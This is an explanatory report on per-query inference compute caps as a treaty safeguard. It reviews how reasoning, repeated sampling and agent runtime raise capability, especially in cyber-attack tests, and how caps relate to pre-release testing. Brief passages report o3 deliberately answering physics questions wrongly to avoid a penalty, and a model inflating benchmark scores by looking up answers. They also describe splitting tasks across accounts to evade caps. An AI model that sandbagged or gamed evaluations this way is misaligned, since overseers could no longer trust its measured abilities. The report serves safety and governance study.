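# Per-query limits on reasoning, sampling and agent runtime for hosted AI models as a treaty safeguard

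## What is a per-query cap, and what is it meant to prevent?

A per-query cap limits how much computation a company may use to answer one request to an AI model. Under a treaty, each state would have to make the companies on its territory stay below the limit and investigate requests that use unusually large amounts of computation. The cap is meant to prevent a model that testers judged safe from becoming dangerous because someone lets it work on a problem for longer than the testers did.

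Per-query caps depend on the difference between training a model and running it. To train a large language model, a developer uses computers to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Inference means running the finished model, and inference compute is the computation this takes. A training run uses compute once, but inference uses it for every request, and one request can take a million times as much as another.

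A per-query cap makes sense only for a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers and which users reach over a network without holding the weights. The provider, meaning the company or other body that runs the model, can measure the work done on each query and stop it at the cap. When people download a model's weights and run them on their own machines, no provider is there to enforce a limit.

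### The path of one request

When a user asks a hosted model to find a security flaw in a large program, the prompt goes to the provider with a key that identifies the user's account, and the provider's software checks that the account has quota left. The software splits the text into tokens, units of a few letters each, and feeds them to the model. The model writes its output one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model's weights.

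Most strong models now reason before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models in late 2024 (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). Such a model first writes reasoning tokens, in which it breaks the problem into parts, tries an approach, finds a mistake and tries another. Users can often choose how much reasoning they want. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways governments could regulate inference, reports that Google's Gemini 3 models have a setting with four levels, from minimal to high. Users pay for the reasoning tokens but cannot always read them. OpenAI, for example, returns only a summary.

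The provider may also run the same prompt several times and return the best or most common answer. Each independent attempt is called a sample. Users can do the same by resending the prompt.

Our user's task probably needs more than text. The model may need to open files, run the program and find where it crashes. To do this, it writes a tool call, a structured instruction that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which reasons about it and writes the next call. A sequence like this, with no person directing each step, is called an agent run, and it can last for hours. Sometimes the software that carries out the calls runs on the provider's machines, and Anthropic and Google both publish separate limits for agents they host. In other cases it runs on the user's own computer, and the provider receives hundreds of separate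 requests and has to work out which ones belong to the same run.

The provider sends a usage record with each reply and also uses it for billing. The record lists the tokens the model read, the tokens it wrote and, for a reasoning model, the reasoning tokens. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found such records in production at all four. The providers also keep a separate count of text they have stored from earlier requests and don't need to process again. None of the four reports how much energy a request uses. Most of the counting that a cap would need is therefore already in place, at least where the provider is willing to count honestly.

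### What a cap could limit

The simplest cap would limit reasoning effort. The provider would either cut off the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and make the model answer with what it had, or stop offering the highest effort settings.

A cap on samples would limit how many attempts the provider makes at one prompt. This matters most where a correct answer is easy to recognise. If a program can check whether an attack on a piece of software works, a user can discard 999 failed attempts and keep the one that succeeds, and a limit on the length of each attempt does little to prevent that.

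For agents, the natural quantity to cap is runtime, measured in hours or in model calls and tool uses. A run made up of many short, individually unremarkable bursts of reasoning can still amount to weeks of skilled human work. A runtime cap would require the provider to stop the run at the limit or ask for authorisation to continue.

All three quantities describe one request, but the danger depends on the task total, which is all the inference compute used for a task across every request and account. A per-query cap limits the task total only to the extent that the task is done within one query, and a user with a home-made agent loop can easily spread it over many.

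This is one reason the proposal pairs the cap with monitoring. The provider would record how much computation each request and account uses, flag those far above the normal range, and have someone review what the user is doing. Most heavy users will be harmless, since long proofs, large software projects and drug research all take a lot of reasoning. The reviewer can consider the purpose of the work, which a fixed cap doesn't account for.

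### The worry behind the proposal

Regulators have mostly tried to identify dangerous models by their training compute, because developers can estimate it before training begins and for years it tracked ability fairly well. But training compute stays the same even if the provider later lets the model reason a hundred times longer on each task.

By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for every weight it uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token therefore needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a plain answer of 1,000 tokens, about 2 × 10^17 for a million reasoning tokens, and about 2 × 10^20 for a thousand samples of a million tokens each. The last figure is a million times the first, but it is still 50,000 times smaller than 10^25 FLOP, the training total at which EU law starts to presume that a model is among the most capable. A rule with a threshold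 on that scale would therefore not distinguish the largest of these queries from the plain answer.

Estimates differ on how much ability the extra computation adds. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly and reasons at length. Ruiloba Portilla, working from benchmark results, finds a less favorable trade-off, in which cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute, and the gains level off. According to the research summary *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, heavy inference in deployed models could "potentially undermine" rules based on training compute, but much depends on whether companies use the new compute to serve customers or to train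 the next model.

Tests of a model's ability have a similar weakness. Suppose testers give a model 100,000 tokens for each attempt to break into a simulated network, and it fails every time. If a customer can then use ten million tokens on a real network, the authorities can't infer much from the test about what the model could do there. Changing the training threshold does not help, because a model of any size can be given more tokens in use than in testing. A cap would prevent this by limiting customers to the token range that the testers examined.

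### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no known law, treaty or official draft caps the inference compute of a single request. Current rules and proposed bills apply to training, developers or a model's abilities.

The European Union has the most concrete of these rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as having systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise. Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, so it could designate a smaller model that reached that level through long reasoning. Designation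 would bring the same duties, which do not include a cap on requests, although a provider might choose to use one to reduce a risk.

The same logic applies to modified models. In the Commission's reading, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Letting a model think longer uses no training compute, so it doesn't count toward that threshold.

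In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari compares the order with the EU Act and a non-statutory British code of practice and describes all three as "silent" on inference. The comparison leaves out China and all other jurisdictions, which is a reason to say "no known law" rather than "no law".

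Several bills are before Congress or soon will be, but none has become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its text of July 22, defines a frontier model by a training threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length, but not the computation a model uses to serve customers. A hundredfold increase in the reasoning budget could plausibly count as a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are a new fine-tuning option, the release of weights and a new feature, and it gives a Commerce Department official 180 days to write the exact criteria. Even if the increase qualified, the only consequence would be a disclosure. LegiScan's *US HB9925*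 lists this original version as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revision.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that revision with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs might well include the inference compute a company uses to have its models do research. The power would probably not extend to a per-query cap, because a customer's request is hardly an input to development. The paper describes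 no such cap in any of the three proposals.

The chances of passage are hard to judge. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation. The leading ideas it lists are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also want companies to keep a "kill switch". The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and relies mainly on measures such as internal and external audits.

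Private proposals for a treaty have also focused on training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has suggested one such agreement. As Ruiloba Portilla describes the proposal, it would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require declaration and approval for those above 10^22, and ban further training of existing models above 10^23. Concern that heavy inference might carry a model past such limits prompted Ruiloba Portilla's analysis.

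### Caps, reporting duties and throughput limits

The EU Act also contains a reporting duty, which people sometimes confuse with a cap. A provider whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or who learns that it will, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider does not have to stop training, and it may argue in the notice that the model poses no systemic risk. A similar duty for inference might require a provider to inform an authority whenever one request used more than ten million reasoning tokens. The user would still receive the answer, whereas a cap at the same level would require the provider to end the work at ten million tokens. The reporting duty interferes much less with legitimate research, but if the answer is a working cyberweapon, the authority learns of it only after the user has it.

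Providers also limit how fast an account may send requests. In the figures Ansari collected, Anthropic allowed 50 requests a minute on its lowest paid tier and 4,000 on its highest numbered tier. Even at the lower rate, an account could send 72,000 requests a day, and the rate limit does not restrict how much reasoning each request uses. Unlike a per-query cap, though, rate limits slow down a user who sends the same problem repeatedly.

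A per-query cap also differs from a limit on a data centre's total throughput. A site that can produce a billion tokens an hour could give a million people 1,000 tokens each or use them all on one person's problem, and a meter on the site's total output would show the same figure either way. A per-query cap of 1,000 tokens would allow the first use but prevent the second from running as a single request. It would not restrict how many such sites a provider may build.

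## How much more can a model do when a task gets more compute?

How much a model gains from more compute depends heavily on the kind of task. In hacking tests, recent models keep solving more problems as their budget rises into the tens of millions of tokens. On questions about medical care, they gain almost nothing after the first 16,000 tokens. Researchers show this with a capability curve, a graph of a model's score against the inference compute it may use. A cap prevents only the gains that lie beyond it on the curve, so a cap set where the curve is already flat does not limit the model's score.

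### One long attempt or many short ones

A user can apply extra compute serially, to one longer attempt in which the model plans, tests its work and revisits its mistakes, or in parallel, to several attempts at the same task that each start from scratch.

A single long attempt can build on the steps it has already completed. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must succeed in order, and each try at a step works half the time. An agent that notices every failure and can retry the failed step will need about 40 tries in total. If it had to start over after each failure, it would need about a million runs from the beginning. The gap is smaller for real agents, which overlook some failures and can't undo others, but many short attempts are still a poor way to complete a long task.

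Parallel attempts have a different advantage, since a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In a long run, the model may settle on a poor approach early and use the rest of its compute refining it. A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a long-running agent periodically replaces the older part of its history with a summary, and some detail is permanently lost.

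Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared the two approaches on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. Four agents worked on each problem in five separate sessions of up to 100 million tokens, and a program scored every solution they submitted. The researchers converted the scores into Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The best of a set of independent attempts gains exactly 400 points each time the number of attempts rises tenfold, because the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to be in the larger set as in the smaller one.

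Early in a run, several agents gained more by continuing than they would have by starting afresh. At the largest budgets, the pooled results showed the reverse for all four agents. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens did better than either a single session or ten short ones with the same total. They led the single session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons. The best human contestants on similar problems kept improving for days after the agents had levelled off, which suggests that the agents ran out of ideas while further improvement was still possible.

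### What repeated attempts add

The gain from parallel attempts follows from simple probability. Let p be the chance that one sample succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent sample has a probability p = 1% of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 10 samples, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 in testing can therefore be almost certain to succeed at least once for a user who pays for 500 samples. When p is small, it takes about 1/p samples to reach a 63% chance, so a success rate of 0.1% would require about 1,000.

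The formula applies to one task with a fixed p. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, usually mixes easy tasks with nearly impossible ones, so its average score rises more slowly than the formula predicts. *FC-SWE* (2026), a study of a training method for coding agents, gave a baseline model several attempts at each of 500 programming tasks. The model needed five attempts per task to solve half of them and ten to solve 60%. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, ten attempts would have solved at least three-quarters. The extra attempts raised average use from 8.2 million to 13.6 million tokens per task.

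Repeated attempts also help only if somebody can recognise the correct one. A programmer can test each answer, but someone asking how to treat an illness usually can't. At a 1% success rate, about five of 500 samples will be right, but a user who picks one at random still has only a 1% chance of getting a right answer. Taking the most common answer doesn't help much unless the right answer turns up more often than any single wrong one.

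In its review of ability measures, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cites earlier experiments on giving models more attempts at each problem. AlphaCode, a programming system, solved almost none of its test problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. In another set of experiments, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of samples grew ten-thousandfold. But where no automatic checker existed, the usual ways of choosing an answer from the samples stopped improving after several hundred.

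Mathematics has a similar advantage to programming, because people or software can check a proof. After one of its models disproved a famous conjecture in geometry in May, OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models succeeded on that problem with different amounts of compute. A single success on a hard problem doesn't show how reliably the model could repeat it, or how much compute that would take.

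### Hacking tests in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published several studies of how hacking ability grows with compute. The studies use two kinds of test. In narrow tasks, the model has to find a hidden piece of text by defeating one or a few protections. In a cyber range, the agent has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

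AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Letting models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The operator needed no special skill to achieve this.

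The 59% is almost certainly a relative gain. The best model averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps on the company network at 10 million tokens. A gain of 59 percentage points would have raised that average to nearly 29 steps, but the best single run in the study completed 22. The industrial range was much harder, and even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps.

AISI and the security firm Irregular then ran narrow tasks at budgets well above the usual ones, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, March 2026). The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the next five points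 would take another 50 million tokens.

About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because 8% of the 71 tasks in the later version of this suite would be about six. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates. The runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so almost anyone could afford this kind of budget.

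On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) fell as the token budget grew, then rose again. It rose because in many long runs the agent had already made a fatal error or was following a hopeless lead. An attacker with a fixed sum to spend would do better to stop such runs and start new ones.

### What the studies count as tokens

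These budgets are not comparable with limits on reasoning tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which reuses AISI's data on the narrow tasks and the company network, counts the text a model reads and its output as well as its reasoning. It excludes the tokens used by a second model that grades some of the answers.

The text a model reads makes up most of the total, because an agent rereads its history on every call. An agent that makes 100 calls, each adding 1,000 tokens, ends with a history of 100,000 tokens but has read about 5 million. Liu and colleagues also count repeated text that the provider had stored. One of their sessions reached 100 million tokens, of which only about 3 million had not come from storage. A cap of 10 million reasoning tokens would therefore allow far more work than an AISI budget of 10 million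 tokens.

### Longer tasks need bigger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, mainly at AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and hacking. Each model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens depending on the benchmark. The software summarised old parts of the history and let the model submit an answer repeatedly. The model learned whether each answer was right in only some runs.

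AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, draws on this work and related data. It reports that the company-network range would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from 14 in the earlier study. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated models' 80% time horizons. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On narrow hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, so 20 times as many tokens made the horizon about seven times as long. These estimates come from a curve fitted to many tasks, and a 14-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model could do any job that would take a hacker 14 hours.

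This is partly because longer tasks involve more work. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task with the time a person would need. The two are related by a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but AISI doesn't specify which quantity is raised to that power. Its examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which would mean that tokens grow faster than human time. Either way, the exponent describes how the tokens needed vary with task length, not how much the success rate rises when one task gets a larger budget.

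Other studies disagree about whether reasoning tokens grow faster than human solving time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses mathematical programming puzzles from a website, finds that the tokens spent per correct answer mostly grow more slowly than human time. But it includes only puzzles that a model already solves fairly reliably, and the chance of success drops sharply as the puzzles get longer. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how hard a problem models can solve without written reasoning, finds instead that a tenfold increase in human time goes with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

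A model may need ten times the tokens for a job ten times as long simply because there is ten times as much to do. This is different from the gain a model gets from working longer on the same problem. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI policy, discusses the distinction in a comment on the forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He estimates by eye that at low budgets, some models' time horizons grow as fast as the fifth power of compute, because the models are only then getting enough tokens to finish anything. At high budgets the returns are much poorer. A cap at low budgets would therefore limit a model far more than the same proportional cut at high budgets.

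### Where the gains run out

Outside hacking, the gains vary widely. The table gives results from McFadyen and colleagues, averaged over six models. The middle column shows the effect of raising the budget beyond the largest that evaluators commonly use. The last column compares one long run at the study's largest budget with ten shorter runs that share that budget.

| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget | One run → ten runs, same total |
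|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million: +0.3 points | 50.1% → 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million → 30 million: +0.3 points | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million → 10 million: +1.3 points | 65.7% → 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million: +11.7 points | 62.5% → 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million: +11.9 points | 41.7% → 60.6% |

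The figures in the middle column partly reflect the starting budgets. Evaluators already give software agents large budgets, so there was less left to gain. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

The plateau was clearest on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens even though the study let them continue to 10 million. Ten separate attempts still did much better than one, because the scoring counted the best of the ten answers, as judged by a list of criteria that doctors wrote. A patient wouldn't have that list, so although a good answer was often among the ten, they would still have to find it.

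Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam too. Repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Even the 9-point gain is a generous estimate, because the study gives credit if any submission was correct, even one the model later abandoned.

To plot score against budget, McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each run first reached its best score, then used the same run to work out the score at every smaller budget. METR points out that an agent may plan differently if it knows its budget, as a person would with a day for a project instead of a week. The low end of these curves could therefore underestimate what an agent would do under a cap it knew about, though METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

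More reasoning doesn't reliably improve an individual result either. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at different reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Each task was run only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark produced reversals about as often as chance would. The drop is therefore poor evidence that extra reasoning did harm, though the result is good evidence that the gains had levelled off.

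The same study found a more serious problem with a software benchmark, where the correct repair was sometimes available in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort dropped from 77% to 59%. Part of the original gain from extra effort may have come from looking up the correct repair.

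A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made more calls and cost more to run with reasoning turned off. On tasks it could solve at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. A limit on reasoning alone may therefore shift the work into more calls, which matters when choosing what to cap.

### Attack and defence

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured budgets in dollars and compared attack with defence. Agents attempted 39 hacking challenges to test attack, and searched security logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated intrusions to test defence. The researchers ran each agent up to a spending limit, usually $2.10 per task, then counted only the successes that had cost no more than $0.80. Their token counts include text that the provider had stored and the model reread.

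On the attack tasks, spending beyond $0.80 raised the solve rate by 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, 10.3 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and 2.6 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 gained little because it had already solved 91.5% of the challenges for $0.80 or less. A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, showed no gain, but its spending limit was only $0.75, so the comparison did not test larger budgets.

Models mostly gained less from higher spending limits when defending than when attacking. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.0% with a limit of $2.10 and 73.9% with $4.20, a difference well within the margin of error. With the higher limit, it made more searches but didn't find much more evidence. GPT-5.5 was an exception. It gained 6.9 points as its limit rose above $0.80, more than it gained on the attack tasks.

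The defence result is uncertain because the questions are old and public. Three of the models scored at least 50% without access to the logs, probably in part because the answers were in their training data. More searching can't add much when a model can already answer from its training. It is too early to conclude that a cap would slow attackers without harming defenders, particularly since defenders also use attack tools to test their own systems.

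Refusals also limit what users can get from a model in these tests, and a larger compute budget does not help when the model refuses the request. Claude Fable 5 refused all the attack tasks and scored zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 91% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87% in a later run, up from 9%, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two runs.

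### Biology and chemistry

No comparable capability curve appears to be public for dangerous work in biology or chemistry. This is a serious gap for a treaty because governments worry most about misuse in a few fields, including these two. HealthBench covers medical advice, which requires quite different skills from making a pathogen or a toxic chemical.

The nearest evidence comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord compared one of Anthropic's first reasoning models with the older model it was probably based on. The reasoning model scored 24 percentage points higher. Ord attributes 15 of those points (63%) to longer reasoning and the rest to better training. On two sets of mathematics problems, Ord attributes 82% and 92% of the gain to longer reasoning.

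Results on exam questions are weak evidence about laboratory work. AISI expects the largest gains where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as it can when it runs a program. A biologist may wait days for an experiment and then not know why it failed. More reasoning could still improve the plan, but the model can't make 500 attempts overnight and keep the one that worked. For the parts of the work done entirely on a computer, the gains from more compute might be closer to those in programming. The hacking results are not a sound substitute for the missing data on laboratory work.

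### Newer models need fewer tokens

What a model can do with a given amount of compute also changes with each generation. On four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues could compare generations, newer models used fewer output tokens on tasks they could solve. The largest savings were in hacking and medical advice, and there was no clear change in advanced mathematics or on Humanity's Last Exam. The bigger improvement was that newer models solved harder tasks and did so more consistently.

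By May 2026, AISI's narrow hacking tasks had become too easy for two of the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the suite with only 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, their success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. A 2.5-million-token cap would have reduced what these two models could do on these tasks far less than it would have for earlier models.

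Models still used large budgets on harder tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, and the network had no human defenders.

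According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 73.1 million tokens and 15.4 hours, and cost $168. A typical run by the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A 24-hour limit on agent runs would have stopped the earlier model's typical run but not its successor's.

Better training also reduces the number of attempts and tokens a model needs to solve a task. In *FC-SWE*, the specially trained model solved half the programming tasks with two attempts and about 3.2 million tokens per task, compared with five attempts and 8.2 million for the baseline.

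Studies agree less on whether newer models also gain more from each additional token. AISI finds that they do, and that the gap between old and new models widens at high budgets. Ruiloba Portilla, using a broader set of benchmark results, finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although newer models score higher at every budget and can make use of larger budgets. In either case, a fixed cap allows more ability with each new generation, though the additional ability available above the cap may also be growing.

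## What would a cap add to capability tests before release?

A cap would keep customers within the budgets that testers examined before release, but testers could also examine larger budgets. A cap therefore matters most for a model that passes at a moderate budget but would fail at a large one, because the provider can sell the model without giving customers the abilities that would have made it fail.

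### The argument for a cap

Many safety rules use a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a provider must restrict a model or add safeguards. Testers check whether a model has reached it by giving the model tasks and limiting the inference compute it can use on each one. The largest amount they allow per task is the tested budget, or B.

The cap should not exceed the budget used in testing, because a provider that sells the model with a larger budget gives customers a system that nobody has measured.

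Suppose a treaty forbids the release of any model with an 80% time horizon above eight hours on hacking tasks. Testers give a new model 2.5 million tokens per task and measure a horizon of two hours, so it passes. The provider then sells it as an agent that can use 50 million tokens, which raises the horizon to 14 hours. Customers can now buy a model well over the limit, although nobody has cheated or made a mistake. The treaty is hypothetical, but AISI measured a gain of about this size in the best models it tested.

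A cap of 2.5 million tokens would hold the horizon at two hours, which may be stricter than necessary. If the horizon follows a straight line between the two measurements on logarithmic scales, it reaches about five hours at 10 million tokens and eight hours at 21 million. The provider could pay for another test at 10 million tokens and, if the model passes, raise the cap to that level. The rule would give providers a commercial reason to test at larger budgets.

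### What the argument assumes

For a cap to work this way, four things have to be true:

- Testers get at least as much out of the model as users will.
- The cap limits the task total, not only each call to the model.
- The model's ability rises with compute without sudden jumps below the cap.
- Testers repeat the tests when the model, its tools or its effort settings change.

Tests often understate what a model can do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) draws on hundreds of agent logs and similar findings from other evaluators. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failures, and supplying a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in one set of tasks caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. Some evaluators counted refusals as failures, although the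 model may be able to do the task if a user gets around the refusal. In one case, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because a high score might bring a penalty.

Users may also find better methods than the testers did. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between gains due to extra inference compute and gains due to better software around the model or restricted assets, such as classified data. A cap limits only the gains from compute. A government agency with a private list of software flaws could do far more with a model than the testers did without using more tokens. Better software also spreads easily once someone publishes it.

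Kirgis and colleagues distinguish two ways a test can mislead. A tight token limit makes the result invalid if the test is supposed to measure a model's hacking ability in general. A test of one combination of model, software and budget may be valid but still not predict how the model performs in real use. A cap makes the budget in use match the budget in the test, but it doesn't make the software match or correct a bad test.

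A regulator could allow for some of this by setting the cap below the tested budget. If the cap were half of B, a user whose software got twice as much out of every token would reach only the level that the testers had measured. The margin wouldn't help if the user's software could do something that the testers' agent couldn't do with any number of tokens.

A limit on each call is much weaker than a limit on the whole task. In their tests outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues allowed models at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call but 5 million to 30 million tokens of all kinds per run. Increasing the total from 1 million to 10 million raised scores in advanced mathematics by almost 12 percentage points. These runs would all have complied with a cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The cap therefore has to apply to the whole task, though users may still try to split a task among several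 accounts.

The same problem arises if the cap limits each run but not the number of runs. Suppose that, with 2.5 million tokens per run, the model completes a 14-hour hacking task, far beyond its two-hour horizon, in only 10% of runs. Twenty independent runs would use at most 50 million tokens and have about an 88% chance of at least one success. If a treaty caps only individual runs, its tests should measure the chance of at least one success in as many runs as a customer can buy.

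Jumps in ability are easy to miss because a capability curve averages results over many tasks. A run on a pass-or-fail task scores 0 until it succeeds, when the score becomes 1, but the average can rise smoothly even if one dangerous task becomes possible only at a particular budget. No model completed AISI's company network with less than 30 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 25 million would have seen partial progress but no complete attack.

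If the cap is no higher than the tested budget, customers can't get a jump in capability that appears only above that budget. The risk is greater when a regulator extrapolates from test results, for instance by allowing 40 million tokens because the results at 10 million and 25 million looked safe.

Ability may also fall as the budget grows toward the cap. On the medical questions, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for the best answer in each run, so their curves cannot show this decline. Testers who looked only at the final answer at B could miss something the model does better at half of B. To avoid this, they could test at several budgets and use the highest result.

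Retesting is simple to require when the provider makes the change, since the provider knows about a new version or tool before customers do. It is harder to require when users improve their own software. Goemans and colleagues mention a new way of combining a model's attempts that let a small open-weight model, with about 4 billion parameters, match o3-mini at high effort without being retrained. They suggest that developers watch leaderboards, code repositories and social media for such methods, and retest models already in use. A cap would help during the retest, because the provider could lower it at once without withdrawing the model.

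### Declaring a budget and testing at it

A provider could also keep the large budget and test at it. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, proposes three reforms along these lines:

- Providers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call that anyone can set in the product. Signed technical specifications and logs fit for an audit would support the declaration.
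- Evaluators run dangerous-capability tests at that maximum, using benchmarks designed for several budgets.
- Providers of high-risk applications keep complete reasoning records, which auditors can see on request. They also disclose any training that makes the written reasoning a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.

These reforms are attractive because no customer would lose a useful service merely because it takes a lot of compute. A drug company could use 50 million tokens as long as the model was safe at that level. None of the reforms needs a research breakthrough, and Caparelli Piochi suggests adding them to an existing EU code as technical annexes.

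In the example above, the provider would declare 50 million tokens, the testers would measure 14 hours, and the model would fail. The provider could then declare 10 million and try again. If the model passed, the provider would have to hold customers to 10 million, or the declaration would be false. A declared maximum is therefore a cap that the provider chooses, and as with a treaty cap, nobody may use more than the testers did. A treaty would mainly add an obligation between states to enforce the cap.

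The proposal refers to the budget per call, which leaves a gap. Caparelli Piochi points out that an agent may make hundreds of calls on one task, and that tests of single calls miss what the agent does by combining them. A provider could truthfully declare 16,000 reasoning tokens per call while its agent made 500 calls and used 8 million tokens on one task, so the declaration should cover the total for the task.

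Caparelli Piochi also warns that the combined inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train the model. This can be true of all customers together, but a task like the one in the example uses far less compute than training. By the usual rule of thumb, processing 50 million tokens with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token takes about 10^19 FLOP. Caparelli Piochi puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 350,000 times as much.

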